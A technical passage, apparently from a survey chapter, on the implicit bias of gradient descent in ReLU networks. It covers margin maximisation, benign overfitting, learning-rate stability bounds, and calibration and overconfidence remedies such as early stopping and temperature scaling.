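In the XOR pattern, one class has clusters at μ₁ and −μ₁ and the other has clusters at μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and of equal length. Opposite inputs belong to the same class, so a flat boundary through the origin is no better than guessing. A leaky-ReLU network could represent the correct boundary, but Frei and colleagues point out that gradient flow reaches a flat one from every starting point.

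The margins differ by about 0.1% across the table, while the errors range from almost zero to chance level. The implicit bias is the same in all four cases, but it helps only when a flat boundary suits the data and the clusters are far enough apart. Bounds that use more of the data's structure can do better. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) derives some for two-layer ReLU networks from the stability of training and the data's intrinsic dimension.

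### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

The second row of the table is a case of benign overfitting, in which a model fits wrong training labels and still predicts well. The direction z contains each training input multiplied by its label. When the network scores that same input, this term contributes 10,000², or 100 million. All the other examples together contribute only a few hundred thousand, so the network fits every label, including the four wrong ones. On a new input, a mislabelled example contributes mostly random noise, because the two inputs are almost orthogonal. The four wrong labels cancel the signal from four correct ones, which reduces the average score from 200,000 to 120,000, still 2.7 standard deviations above zero.

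The third row shows harmful overfitting with correct labels. The network again fits every training label, but its average score on a new input is 8,000, far less than the scores' standard deviation of 45,000. An ideal classifier would make almost no errors, since the cluster centres are 40 standard deviations apart.

Frei and colleagues cite proofs that overfitting can be harmless or harmful in trained networks. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett proved that two-layer networks with smoothed leaky ReLUs reach the best possible error rate, up to constants, on high-dimensional clusters. Cao and co-authors found that overfitting in two-layer convolutional networks is harmful when the signal is weak relative to the noise and harmless when it is strong.

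### Accurate but easy to fool

The same calculation shows that an accurate network can be very sensitive to adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. In the first row of the table, a new input has length 10,000 but lies only about 4.5 units from the decision boundary on average, so moving it about 0.045% of its length against z is enough to change the predicted label. With the ideal boundary, which is at right angles to μ, the average distance would be 100 units.

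The training examples are also closer to the boundary than they need to be. For n orthogonal inputs of length 1, the distance is 1/√n, which is 0.01 when n is 10,000. One small step in the direction −z changes the predicted label of every positive example. Yet a two-layer ReLU network with one neuron per example can tolerate any perturbation shorter than ½:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ max(0, xᵢ·x − ½).

If x is within ½ of training input xᵢ, then xᵢ·x is greater than ½ and neuron i is active. The other neurons are inactive because their inner products with x are below ½, so the network predicts the label yᵢ.

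Gradient descent tends to reach the fragile solution because the max-margin problem defines margin relative to the size of the weights, not by distance in input space. When both layers are trained, each neuron's weight size is the product of the lengths of its input and output weights, as in Chizat and Bach's analysis. Scaled to a margin of 1, the robust network has a total weight size of 2.24n, counting its bias terms, while a network with one neuron per class has a total of at most √(2n). For n = 10,000, the totals are about 22,400 and at most about 141.

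Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved, under assumptions similar to those of Frei and colleagues, that margin maximisation also leads plain ReLU networks to non-robust solutions. In 2023 Frei, Vardi and co-authors proved both sides of the effect for ReLU networks on clustered data. Gradient flow reaches networks that generalise well but are vulnerable to small perturbations, although robust networks that fit the same data exist. (How robustness changes during long training runs is an empirical question.)

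### Is gradient descent needed at all?

Another way to test the role of implicit bias is to remove gradient descent. Guess-and-check draws random weights until a network fits every training label. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported that networks found this way, or by other methods without gradients, generalised about as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. They argued for the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well occupy more of the weight space than solutions that generalise badly.

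Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison by training 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method on 16 examples to distinguish the digits 0 and 7. The training sets have to be small because a random labelling matches n labels with probability 2^(−n), so the number of guesses needed grows roughly exponentially with n.

Average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for random search when the initial weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done. Gradient descent reached 96.3% with a standard initialisation with smaller weights. The accuracy of random search stayed the same, because rescaling the layers of a homogeneous network doesn't change its predictions.

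With large initial weights, the gradient becomes tiny soon after the network fits its labels, before the margin can grow. Peleg and Hein therefore conclude that the original comparison was between random search and gradient descent that had effectively stopped early.

They also started gradient descent from networks that random search had found. These networks already fitted every training label, yet further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases. This is direct evidence that training beyond perfect accuracy can help, at least on very small datasets. The larger margins that came with it are probably only part of the reason. When Peleg and Hein stopped gradient descent after one epoch, its margins were similar to those from random search, but its test accuracy was still higher at the same margin. (They measured margin as the difference between the two logits divided by the network's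 largest observed gradient with respect to its input.)

The architecture matters too, since random networks that fit 16 labels got 83% of new digits right, where guessing would get 50%. Widening the networks gave larger margins and better accuracy with gradient descent but made little difference with random search. Adding layers made the results of random search worse, and those of gradient descent either worsened or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent and the harm from depth to the architecture, but add that deeper networks may well do better with more data.

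Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data can generalise when a much smaller network explains the data. Suppose a fraction e^(−K) of all weight settings closely matches the true function and so fits any training set. A setting with an error rate above t fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − t)^n, which is less than e^(−tn). Among the settings that fit, the fraction with error rates above t is therefore typically no more than about e^(K − tn), which is tiny once t is somewhat larger than K/n.

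The remaining task is to show that K is small. A large ReLU network of width W and depth D can contain a small one of width w and depth d while most of its other weights take almost any value. Only about wW weights per layer have to be close to particular values. Madhow and Wang obtain an error rate of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. For W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. Their main theorem is for regression, and they have a similar result for classification.

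The bound still grows with the width W, so it doesn't show that extra width leaves generalisation unharmed. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is also of order Wε, so at a width of 1,000 it is informative only when fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong. Because it is an upper bound, gradient descent may still find better networks than random search does.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analysed matrix factorisation, a simple model in which a product of weight matrices has to reproduce a partly observed matrix. In this model, random search generalises worse as the factors get wider, and provably worse than gradient descent. It generalises better with more factors, whereas in Peleg and Hein's experiments more layers made random search worse and width hardly affected it. How well random solutions generalise therefore depends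 on the architecture and the task, as does the advantage of gradient descent.

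## Does a large learning rate prevent overconfident solutions?

A constant learning rate limits where gradient descent can converge, because steps near a sharply curved minimum move the weights away from it. With the squared loss, this can stop a ReLU network from fitting noisy labels. With the logistic loss, the curvature shrinks as the network becomes confident, so the learning rate does not rule out overconfident solutions, although training may still fail to reach them.

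### Where gradient descent can settle

Near a minimum, the training loss is approximately quadratic, so the sharpness threshold of 2/η for a quadratic applies there too. If the sharpness exceeds 2/η, any displacement from the minimum along the sharpest direction grows until the weights leave the neighbourhood. Otherwise, the weights can stay near the minimum.

This argument applies only to small displacements, and it doesn't show whether training ever gets near a stable minimum. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore study every network whose sharpness is at most 2/η, whether or not it is at a minimum, in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*. The edge of stability is an empirical reason to study this larger set, since sharpness tends to stay near 2/η even while the weights are still moving.

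### Noisy labels and the squared loss

A two-layer ReLU network with a single input x is a piecewise linear function, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. We can measure how much it bends by adding up the absolute changes in slope, written ∫|f″(x)|dx. Let the inputs lie between −x_max and x_max, with x_max at least 1, and let ℒ be half the mean squared error. Qiao and colleagues proved that if the sharpness is at most 2/η, then

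∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max√(2ℒ).

The factor g(x) depends only on the training inputs. For inputs spaced evenly over [−1, 1], it is 0.14 at the centre and 0.0013 at x = 0.8, so the limit on bending is about 100 times tighter at the centre. A neuron with a kink near the centre is active on many examples, so large weights make ∇f large on all of them, which raises the sharpness. A neuron with a kink near the edge can be active on just the few examples between the kink and the edge, so large weights raise the sharpness less.

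To fit noisy labels exactly, a network's slope must change a lot. Suppose the true function is zero and the labels are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring inputs are about 2/n apart, so the slopes between them are of order σn, and the n changes of slope add up to order σn². Qiao and colleagues proved that the sharpness of any exact fit is at least of this order, however wide the network. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle on such a fit unless the learning rate is of order 1/n² or smaller.

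With 100 points on [−1, 1] and σ = 1, joining the points with straight lines takes a total bending of about 9,500, or about 350 after weighting by g. The sharpness must then be at least 690, so the learning rate has to be below 0.003. With 1,000 points it has to be below 0.00003. (Du and colleagues' theorem that wide networks fit the squared loss exactly does not conflict with this, because it assumes a small enough learning rate.)

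A network that cannot fit the noise may still learn the underlying function. Qiao and colleagues show that, on an interval away from the edges of the data, the network's mean squared error against the true function is at most of order n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. This is the best possible rate for functions with limited bending, whereas fixed-kernel methods can do no better than n^(−2/3). The result assumes that the network's training loss on that interval is no higher than the true function's. This held in their experiments, but the theory does not guarantee it. If the learning rate is too high, no stable network can bend enough to match the true function.

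### More input dimensions

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input features d grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. For n training examples, it bounds the gap between training and test error by order n^(−1/(2d+2)) and proves that no guarantee for all stable networks can shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). With d = 10, halving the upper bound takes about 4 million times as many examples. Even at the faster rate, halving it would take about 45 times as many. For networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay, halving a known bound of order n^(−1/4) takes only 16 times as many examples in any dimension.

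A large learning rate again constrains the network least near the edge of the data. A high-dimensional ball has exponentially many separate regions near its surface, and a neuron that is active in only one of them can have large weights without adding much sharpness. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering. They trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in 10 dimensions, at a learning rate of 0.9. The sharpness hovered around 2/η, as expected, but after training each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The error against the true function was 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had fitted the noise. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, the error was 0.055.

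When the training inputs lie on a sphere, stability offers almost no protection against overfitting. A single neuron can separate any one point from all the others, and averaging the loss over n examples divides that neuron's contribution to the curvature by n. Liang and colleagues use this in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* to fit any labels of size at most D with at most n neurons and a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 300 examples with labels of 1 and −1, the sharpness is at most 1.01, so the fit is stable at any learning rate up to 1.98.

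Real data may be more favourable because they often lie near low-dimensional structures. If the inputs come from a mixture of m-dimensional balls, the same paper gives a rate of n^(−1/(2m+4)), regardless of the number of features. In an experiment with 50 features and a noise variance of 1, the error against the true function was 1.02 for inputs on a sphere but 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines. Networks resisted fitting the noise for tens of thousands of steps when the inputs were MNIST images, but fitted it quickly when the inputs were Gaussian.

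### Why confident networks pass the stability test

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, showed that the logistic loss allows stable fits to noise even with a single input feature. Their construction takes n evenly spaced inputs on [−1, 1] with any labels at all. The network has the same margin γ on every example and follows a straight line between neighbouring inputs. (Here γ is a raw margin, not a normalised one.)

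The slope between neighbours is at most γ(n − 1), so each kink changes it by at most twice that. One neuron produces each kink, and the change in slope is the product of its input and output weights, so both weights can be of order √(nγ). The gradient ∇f at any example then has about 3n entries of at most this order, which makes its squared length of order n²γ + 1. The logistic loss multiplies this by p(1 − p), which is at most e^(−γ). The remaining part of the Hessian is at most 2e^(−γ), so the sharpness is at most a constant times

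(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

The factor n²γ reflects the bending needed to fit the labels, as with the squared loss. But the exponential eventually outweighs it, so for any learning rate η, a large enough margin γ brings the sharpness below 2/η. With n = 100 and the constant set to 1, the expression is 337 at γ = 5, 4.5 at γ = 10 and 0.046 at γ = 15. The last value is below 2/η for any learning rate up to 43. A constant of 20 would raise the required margin by only about 3.

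A network can therefore be flat because it is smooth or because it is very confident, and either kind passes the stability test. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) notes the same problem for linear classifiers on separable data. The very confident networks are not actually minima, so gradient descent keeps raising their confidence, and the curvature no longer prevents this.

### Between the uncertain points

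Flatness does restrict the network where its predictions are uncertain. Choose a threshold γ and call an example uncertain if |f(x)| ≤ γ. Let n_γ be the number of uncertain examples, and let Γ(γ) be the value of p(1 − p) at a logit of γ. Qiao and Wang proved that if the sharpness is at most 2/η, then

1 + 2∫|f″(x)| h(x) dx ≤ n/(n_γ Γ(γ)) · (2/η + 2x_maxℒ),

where ℒ is now the average logistic loss. The factor h is like g but depends only on the uncertain examples, so it is zero outside the outermost two. The proof uses the fact that each uncertain example contributes at least Γ(γ)∇f∇fᵀ, divided by n, to the main part of the Hessian.

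Suppose η is 0.1 and a network has margin γ on each of 100 evenly spaced points on [−1, 1] with random labels. We can compare the weighted bending ∫|f″|h dx that the inequality allows with the amount needed to join the points by straight lines:

| Margin γ | Confidence | Bending allowed | Bending needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 52 | 354 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1,500 | 1,770 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 220,000 | 3,540 |

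The inequality rules out this fit at margins up to about 5. At larger margins, the bending the inequality allows grows exponentially, while the bending needed for the fit grows only in proportion to γ.

The inequality alone can't rule out an overconfident network, because such a network may have no uncertain examples. Qiao and Wang therefore also assume that the network's excess risk tends to zero as n grows, however slowly. The excess risk is the network's expected logistic loss on freshly drawn labels minus the true function's. If the true probability of a label is close to 50% in some region, a network with a small excess risk cannot be very confident at many points there. The true function's uncertain region can then replace the network's.

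Between the outermost points of that region, and slightly inside them, the excess risk is at most of order n^(−2/5), which matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. One version of the theorem assumes that:

- the sharpness is at most 2/η, and no kink lies exactly on a training input;
- the network's outputs stay below a constant B in absolute value;
- the norm of the weights grows more slowly than n, by at least some power of n;
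- the network's training loss on the interval is no higher than the true function's;
- the true function is bounded by B and has limited bending.

The bound doesn't depend on the width of the network. Ten times as many examples reduce it by a factor of about 2.5, while a learning rate ten times as large reduces it by a factor of at most 1.6. But the bound grows roughly in proportion to B, so it gives no guarantee for a network whose logits grow without limit. It also assumes that the network already generalises to some extent, and flatness then improves the rate.

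### What training reached in experiments

Qiao and Wang tested these predictions using a network of 400 neurons and 80, 160 or 400 evenly spaced inputs on [−2, 2]. The true logit was 1 − |x|, so the probability of the label +1 ranged from 27% at the ends to 73% in the middle. On average, about 38% of the labels disagree with the more likely class, and a network must fit them all to reach perfect training accuracy.

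The experiments used constant learning rates from 0.01 to 1, starting from random weights. High rates gave smooth functions close to the true one. Lower rates gave a lower training loss but more bending, and at the lowest rates the networks clearly overfitted. The excess risk was lowest at an intermediate rate. With more examples, the networks overfitted less, and at a fixed learning rate the total bending did not increase. In every run, the training loss was below that of the true function, as the theorem requires.

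None of these runs converged to an interpolating solution with unbounded logits, even at a learning rate of 0.01. Qiao and Wang explain that sharpness falls again once the network is confident enough, but in these runs it reached 2/η first.

Their inequality may explain why the number of points matters. If all the margins grow together from zero, the sharpness for random labels on [−2, 2] must reach a peak of at least about 1 with 10 points, 130 with 80 points and 3,500 with 400 points. The stability threshold is 2 at a learning rate of 1 and 200 at a learning rate of 0.01. This estimate does not explain the run with 80 points at the lowest learning rate, and the margins may not grow together in real training.

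With only 10 data points, training did reach an overconfident solution. Qiao and Wang gave the points coin-flip labels and trained a 20-neuron network for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 1. The network eventually fit every label and grew more confident, while the sharpness fell unevenly towards zero without hovering at 2/η.

They also started some networks in the overconfident region, with 80 points and slightly more than 80 neurons. The highest learning rate that did not make training diverge was 0.005 with initial margins of about 5, and 0.5 with initial margins of about 10. The expression (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ) predicts a 74-fold increase, close to the observed 100-fold increase. Over a million steps, both networks became more confident very slowly. Confidence grew faster where neighbouring points shared a label than where the labels alternated. A constant learning rate can thus keep training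 out of the overconfident region, but it doesn't move a network out once it is there.

### Does training fit every label?

Qiao and Wang's experiments call into question whether training reaches the late phase that the theorems assume. Lyu and Li's theorem applies only once the total logistic loss is below ln 2, which for 400 examples means an average below 0.0017. The true function has an average loss of about 0.65, so a network that learns it well is far from the late phase, and the theorem doesn't predict that its confidence will keep growing.

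A network can also fail to fit its labels without large steps. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) studied gradient flow from small random weights. Under a restricted model of the data, once n is above order d³ log d, the network ends up close to the ordinary least-squares solution at any width, even when it has enough neurons to fit the labels exactly.

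The premise that a network fits every training label is more plausible when there are many features relative to the number of examples. Leaky-ReLU networks provably fit every label on nearly orthogonal data, and image classifiers have fitted random labels on CIFAR-10. Evidence from one-dimensional regression and classification with many noisy labels may not apply to such cases.

In some settings, a larger learning rate even helps a network fit wrong labels. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained ReLU networks to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of them deliberately mislabelled. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split each run in two, keeping the learning rate in one branch and halving it in the other. They compared the branches at equal values of the learning rate times the number of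 steps. With the cross-entropy loss, only the mislabelled group, of those they tracked, benefited from the higher rate. The gradients of confidently classified images had almost vanished, while those of the mislabelled images remained large and dominated the sharpest direction.

High learning rates can also produce large logits directly. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) explains that training with the cross-entropy loss can remain stable even when the logits diverge as networks get wider, because the logits affect the updates only through the softmax probabilities, which stay between 0 and 1. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that high rates made networks rely less on misleading shortcuts in the training data. They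 attribute this partly to overconfidence during training, because confident mistakes on examples that contradict a shortcut produce large gradients.

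## Is the growing confidence justified on new data?

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set), with a constant learning rate and no penalty on the weights. On validation images, which the network never trained on, the error fell while the loss rose:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
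|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The error can fall while the loss rises because the error only counts mistakes, but the loss also depends on how confident the network is in each one. Suppose a two-class network gets 12 of 100 test images wrong and every logit has size 2. The average loss is 0.37. If it later gets 9 wrong and every logit has size 10, the average loss is 0.90. In the CIFAR-10 run, if the misclassified images account for nearly all the validation loss, their average loss rose from about 4 to about 13. A loss of 13 means the network gives the true class a probability of about two in a million.

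For linear classifiers, the rise in validation loss follows from the theorem that w is close to ŵ log t. If the max-margin boundary misclassifies a validation example, the loss on that example grows in proportion to log t, while the losses on correctly classified examples vanish. Even one misclassified example therefore makes the validation loss grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues advise using validation error instead of validation loss to decide how long to train.

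That is good advice if only the predicted labels matter, but the network's probabilities are worse at epoch 4,000 than at epoch 50. The table also gives only weak evidence that very long training helps. Most of the improvement in error came before epoch 400, and the later drop from 9.1% to 8.9% is a difference of 20 images in 10,000, from a single run.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used to compare image and text classifiers. It groups n predictions into bins by confidence, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

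ECE = Σ (bin size / n) · |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. On 60 of them, its confidence averages 95% and 51 (85%) are right. On the other 40, its confidence averages 70% and 26 (65%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 5 = 8 percentage points.

If the logits keep growing, all the confidences approach 100% and the ECE approaches the error rate. On the training set that limit is zero, because every prediction is right. More confidence therefore always improves calibration on the fitted training data, but it makes calibration worse on test data once confidence exceeds accuracy.

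Guo and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes, compared with 4.9% for a much older five-layer design. As they trained a variant of the deep network, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test loss rose, much as in Soudry and colleagues' run. ECE grew with depth and width and shrank with stronger weight decay. They suggest that a network with more capacity can lower its training loss further by raising its confidence, but they don't claim to have shown causation.

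A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that gives each a probability of 50% on every input has an ECE of zero. The measured value also depends on how the predictions are binned, and Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that binned estimates are biased.

### Size affects calibration, direction affects accuracy

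Berta and colleagues instead split the expected test loss into refinement error and calibration error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain if each predicted probability were replaced with the actual frequency of the label among inputs that receive that prediction. It measures how well the predictions separate the classes. Calibration error is the loss that this replacement removes. If the 100 predictions above come from a two-class task with just those two confidence levels, replacing 95% with 85% and 70% with 65% lowers the average loss from 0.557 to 0.513, so the refinement error is 0.513 and the calibration error is 0.044.

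In a simple model, these two parts correspond closely to the direction and the length of the weight vector. Suppose the classifier is linear and the two classes are equally common Gaussians with the same covariance, centred at μ and −μ. Let s be the score w·x divided by its standard deviation within a class. Then s has variance 1 and a mean of a/2 for one class and −a/2 for the other, where a depends only on the direction of w. Comparing the two class densities gives a·s as the correct logit. The classifier's logit is b·s, where b is proportional to the length of w, so the classifier is calibrated exactly when b = a.

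With a = 2, the error rate is 15.9% whatever b is. If training has raised b to 6, every logit is three times too large. Inputs with s = 1 get a confidence of 99.8%, but their predictions are right only 88% of the time. Dividing w by 3 removes the calibration error and leaves the refinement error and the predicted labels unchanged.

Late in training on separable data, b grows without limit while a settles at the value for the max-margin direction, so b does not stay near a. Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet, which is a ReLU network, on CIFAR-10. They found that the two parts of its loss on validation images, calibration error and refinement error, reached their lowest values at different epochs.

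### Noisy labels in an overparameterised linear classifier

If the labels are uncertain, fitting all of them can harm the direction as well as the confidence. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, using Gaussian inputs and labels that are +1 with probability σ(w*·x) for some true weight vector w*. The true logits have bounded variance, so even the best classifier makes a constant proportion of mistakes. There are at least as many independent features as training examples, so the training data are linearly separable despite the noise.

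They measure calibration by the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities at each input. This is stricter than ECE, since a classifier that always answers 50% no longer passes. The average squared difference is also at most half the excess loss (the test loss minus that of w*), so an excess loss of 0.02 means the predicted probabilities have a root-mean-square error of at most 10 percentage points.

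As gradient descent continues indefinitely, the weights grow and every predicted probability tends to 0 or 1. Where the true probability is 70%, the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities therefore approaches either 0.09 or 0.49. Wu and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the calibration error stays above a positive constant and the test loss goes to infinity. The test-loss result extends easily to a homogeneous ReLU network whose weights converge in direction, if the limiting network gives some test example a nonzero logit of the wrong sign.

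Stopping early avoids this. For gradient descent from zero with a small enough learning rate η, the average training loss ℒ satisfies, for every fixed vector u,

‖wₜ − u‖²/(2ηt) + ℒ(wₜ) ≤ ℒ(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

While the training loss is above ℒ(u), this implies ‖wₜ − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, so wₜ is at most twice as long as u. If training stops when the loss reaches ℒ(u), the resulting weights fit the training data as well as u and have comparable length. Standard bounds for short weight vectors then show that the test loss is close to the training loss.

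When w* has finite length, u can be w* itself. Training then stops long before the classifier fits every label. If the more likely label always had a true probability of 80%, w* would have an average training loss of about 0.50 and get about a fifth of the training labels wrong. When w* is infinitely long, u can be the part of w* in the few directions that matter most, with more directions included as n grows. The excess loss tends to zero in every such problem. If the i-th feature has variance 1/i² and every true weight is 1, the bound falls like n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about eight times as many examples.

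Rescaling the final weights would make the loss finite, but it wouldn't change the error rate, which depends only on the direction of w. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for problems in which only a few features affect the label and the number of features is of order n log n. With high probability, the error rate of every classifier that fits all n noisy labels exceeds the best possible error rate by at least a constant times 1/√(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to 10¹². Any classifier that fits every label therefore needs exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many.

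The result shows that one can't count on benign overfitting, though it doesn't contradict the cases described earlier, which rely on special features of the data. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both the test loss and the test error were low at a well-chosen stopping time and rose as gradient descent began to fit every label. On CIFAR-10 the test error kept falling, probably in part because the labels are much less noisy.

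These theorems are about linear classifiers, and the calibration guarantee assumes that the logistic model is correct. The stopping time also depends on w*, which nobody knows in practice. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a usable algorithm.

### Calibration and sharpness during training

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (April 2026), Morosini and colleagues tracked calibration while training small neural networks. Their main network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units. They trained it with the cross-entropy loss on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and held out another 5,000. At each stage they compared the ECE with the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian without the term that comes from the curvature of the logits.

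On the training images, both quantities started low, rose as the network entered the edge of stability, and later fell. The table gives their correlation over training, averaged over four learning rates. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the worst loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. AdamW is Adam with weight decay.

| Optimiser | Correlation on training data | Correlation on test data |
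|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| SAM | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| AdamW | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Muon | 0.63 | −0.10 |

The margins explain why the two move together on the training set. Let Q be the average of e^(−q) over the examples, where q is again each example's margin. Once a network with K classes predicts every label correctly, its ECE is just the average probability it gives to wrong classes. For one example this probability lies between e^(−q)/K and (K − 1)e^(−q), so

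Q/K ≤ ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q.

The Gauss–Newton sharpness is at most 2C²(K − 1)Q, where C bounds how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights. With ten classes and every margin equal to 10, the ECE is between 0.0005% and 0.04%. As the margins grow, the ECE shrinks exponentially, and so does the sharpness bound if C doesn't grow too fast.

The upper bound on ECE still holds on test data, but it soon becomes useless. A misclassified example with a margin of −10 contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to the sum used to compute Q. If one test example in a thousand is like this, the bound is about 200, even though ECE cannot exceed 1. Training directly raises the margins of the training examples, but not those of the test examples that the network gets wrong.

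Muon is the clearest case of this gap. It produced unusually large training margins and a training ECE near zero, but its test ECE stayed high. SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary gradient descent did, yet its training ECE peaked at a similar level. Low sharpness alone therefore doesn't seem to produce good calibration, which fits the existence of flat but overconfident solutions.

The main network uses tanh units, which level off for large inputs, so the theorems on homogeneous ReLU networks don't cover it. Morosini and colleagues also trained a 20-layer ReLU ResNet on 45,000 images. With stochastic gradient descent, it reached 100% training accuracy and a training ECE of 0.0%, but its test accuracy was 75.2% and its test ECE was 8.1%. They then added two penalties to the loss, one on changes in the prediction under small adversarial perturbations and one on how steeply the margin varies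 with the input. With Muon, the penalties cut the test ECE from 6.5% to 1.9% without lowering accuracy. They made little difference with SAM, whose test ECE was already 2.0%.

### Inputs far from the training data

ReLU networks are also overconfident on inputs unlike anything in the training set, for a reason unrelated to long training. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input x by a growing factor α makes the confidence tend to 100%.

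A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A ray from the origin can't return to a convex region once it has left, so beyond some distance it stays in a single region. There, the gap between the two highest logits grows linearly with distance from the origin, and the softmax confidence approaches 100%, unless both logits have the same slope along the ray. The proof works for any piecewise linear network, including those with biases and skip connections, and for weights of any size.

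The max-margin solution of the three-point network, f(x) = 2|x| − 1, grows more confident away from the training data. Its confidence is 73% at x = 1, the outermost training input. At x = 10, far from any training data, the logit is 19 and the confidence is 99.9999994%. Dividing all the logits by 10 lowers this to 87%, but at x = 100 the confidence is again almost 100%. Growing weights make the problem worse because the network then reaches a given confidence closer to the data.

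Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up images of random noise until a trained network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to real images. But when they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

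They reduced the problem by also training on noise images. Their method searches near each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence there. On CIFAR-10, the average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and the test error did not rise. The average confidence on images from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of object, stayed at 76.4%. The network still became fully confident once the noise was scaled up enough, as the theorem requires.

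Another approach is to average predictions over a range of plausible weights. According to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to mitigate overconfidence in binary classification. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, explain why some overconfidence can remain. Far from the data, the average logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio levels off instead of falling to zero. The paper's solution is to add infinitely many ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the average logit, and the prediction tends towards 50%.

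### Early stopping, weight decay and temperature scaling

The standard remedies act on different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Size of the logits | Direction of the weights | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Stops growing | Keeps its value from an earlier stage | Still overconfident |
| Weight decay | Settles at a finite value | Changes, because the penalty affects training | Still overconfident |
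| Temperature scaling | Corrected after training | Unchanged | Still overconfident |

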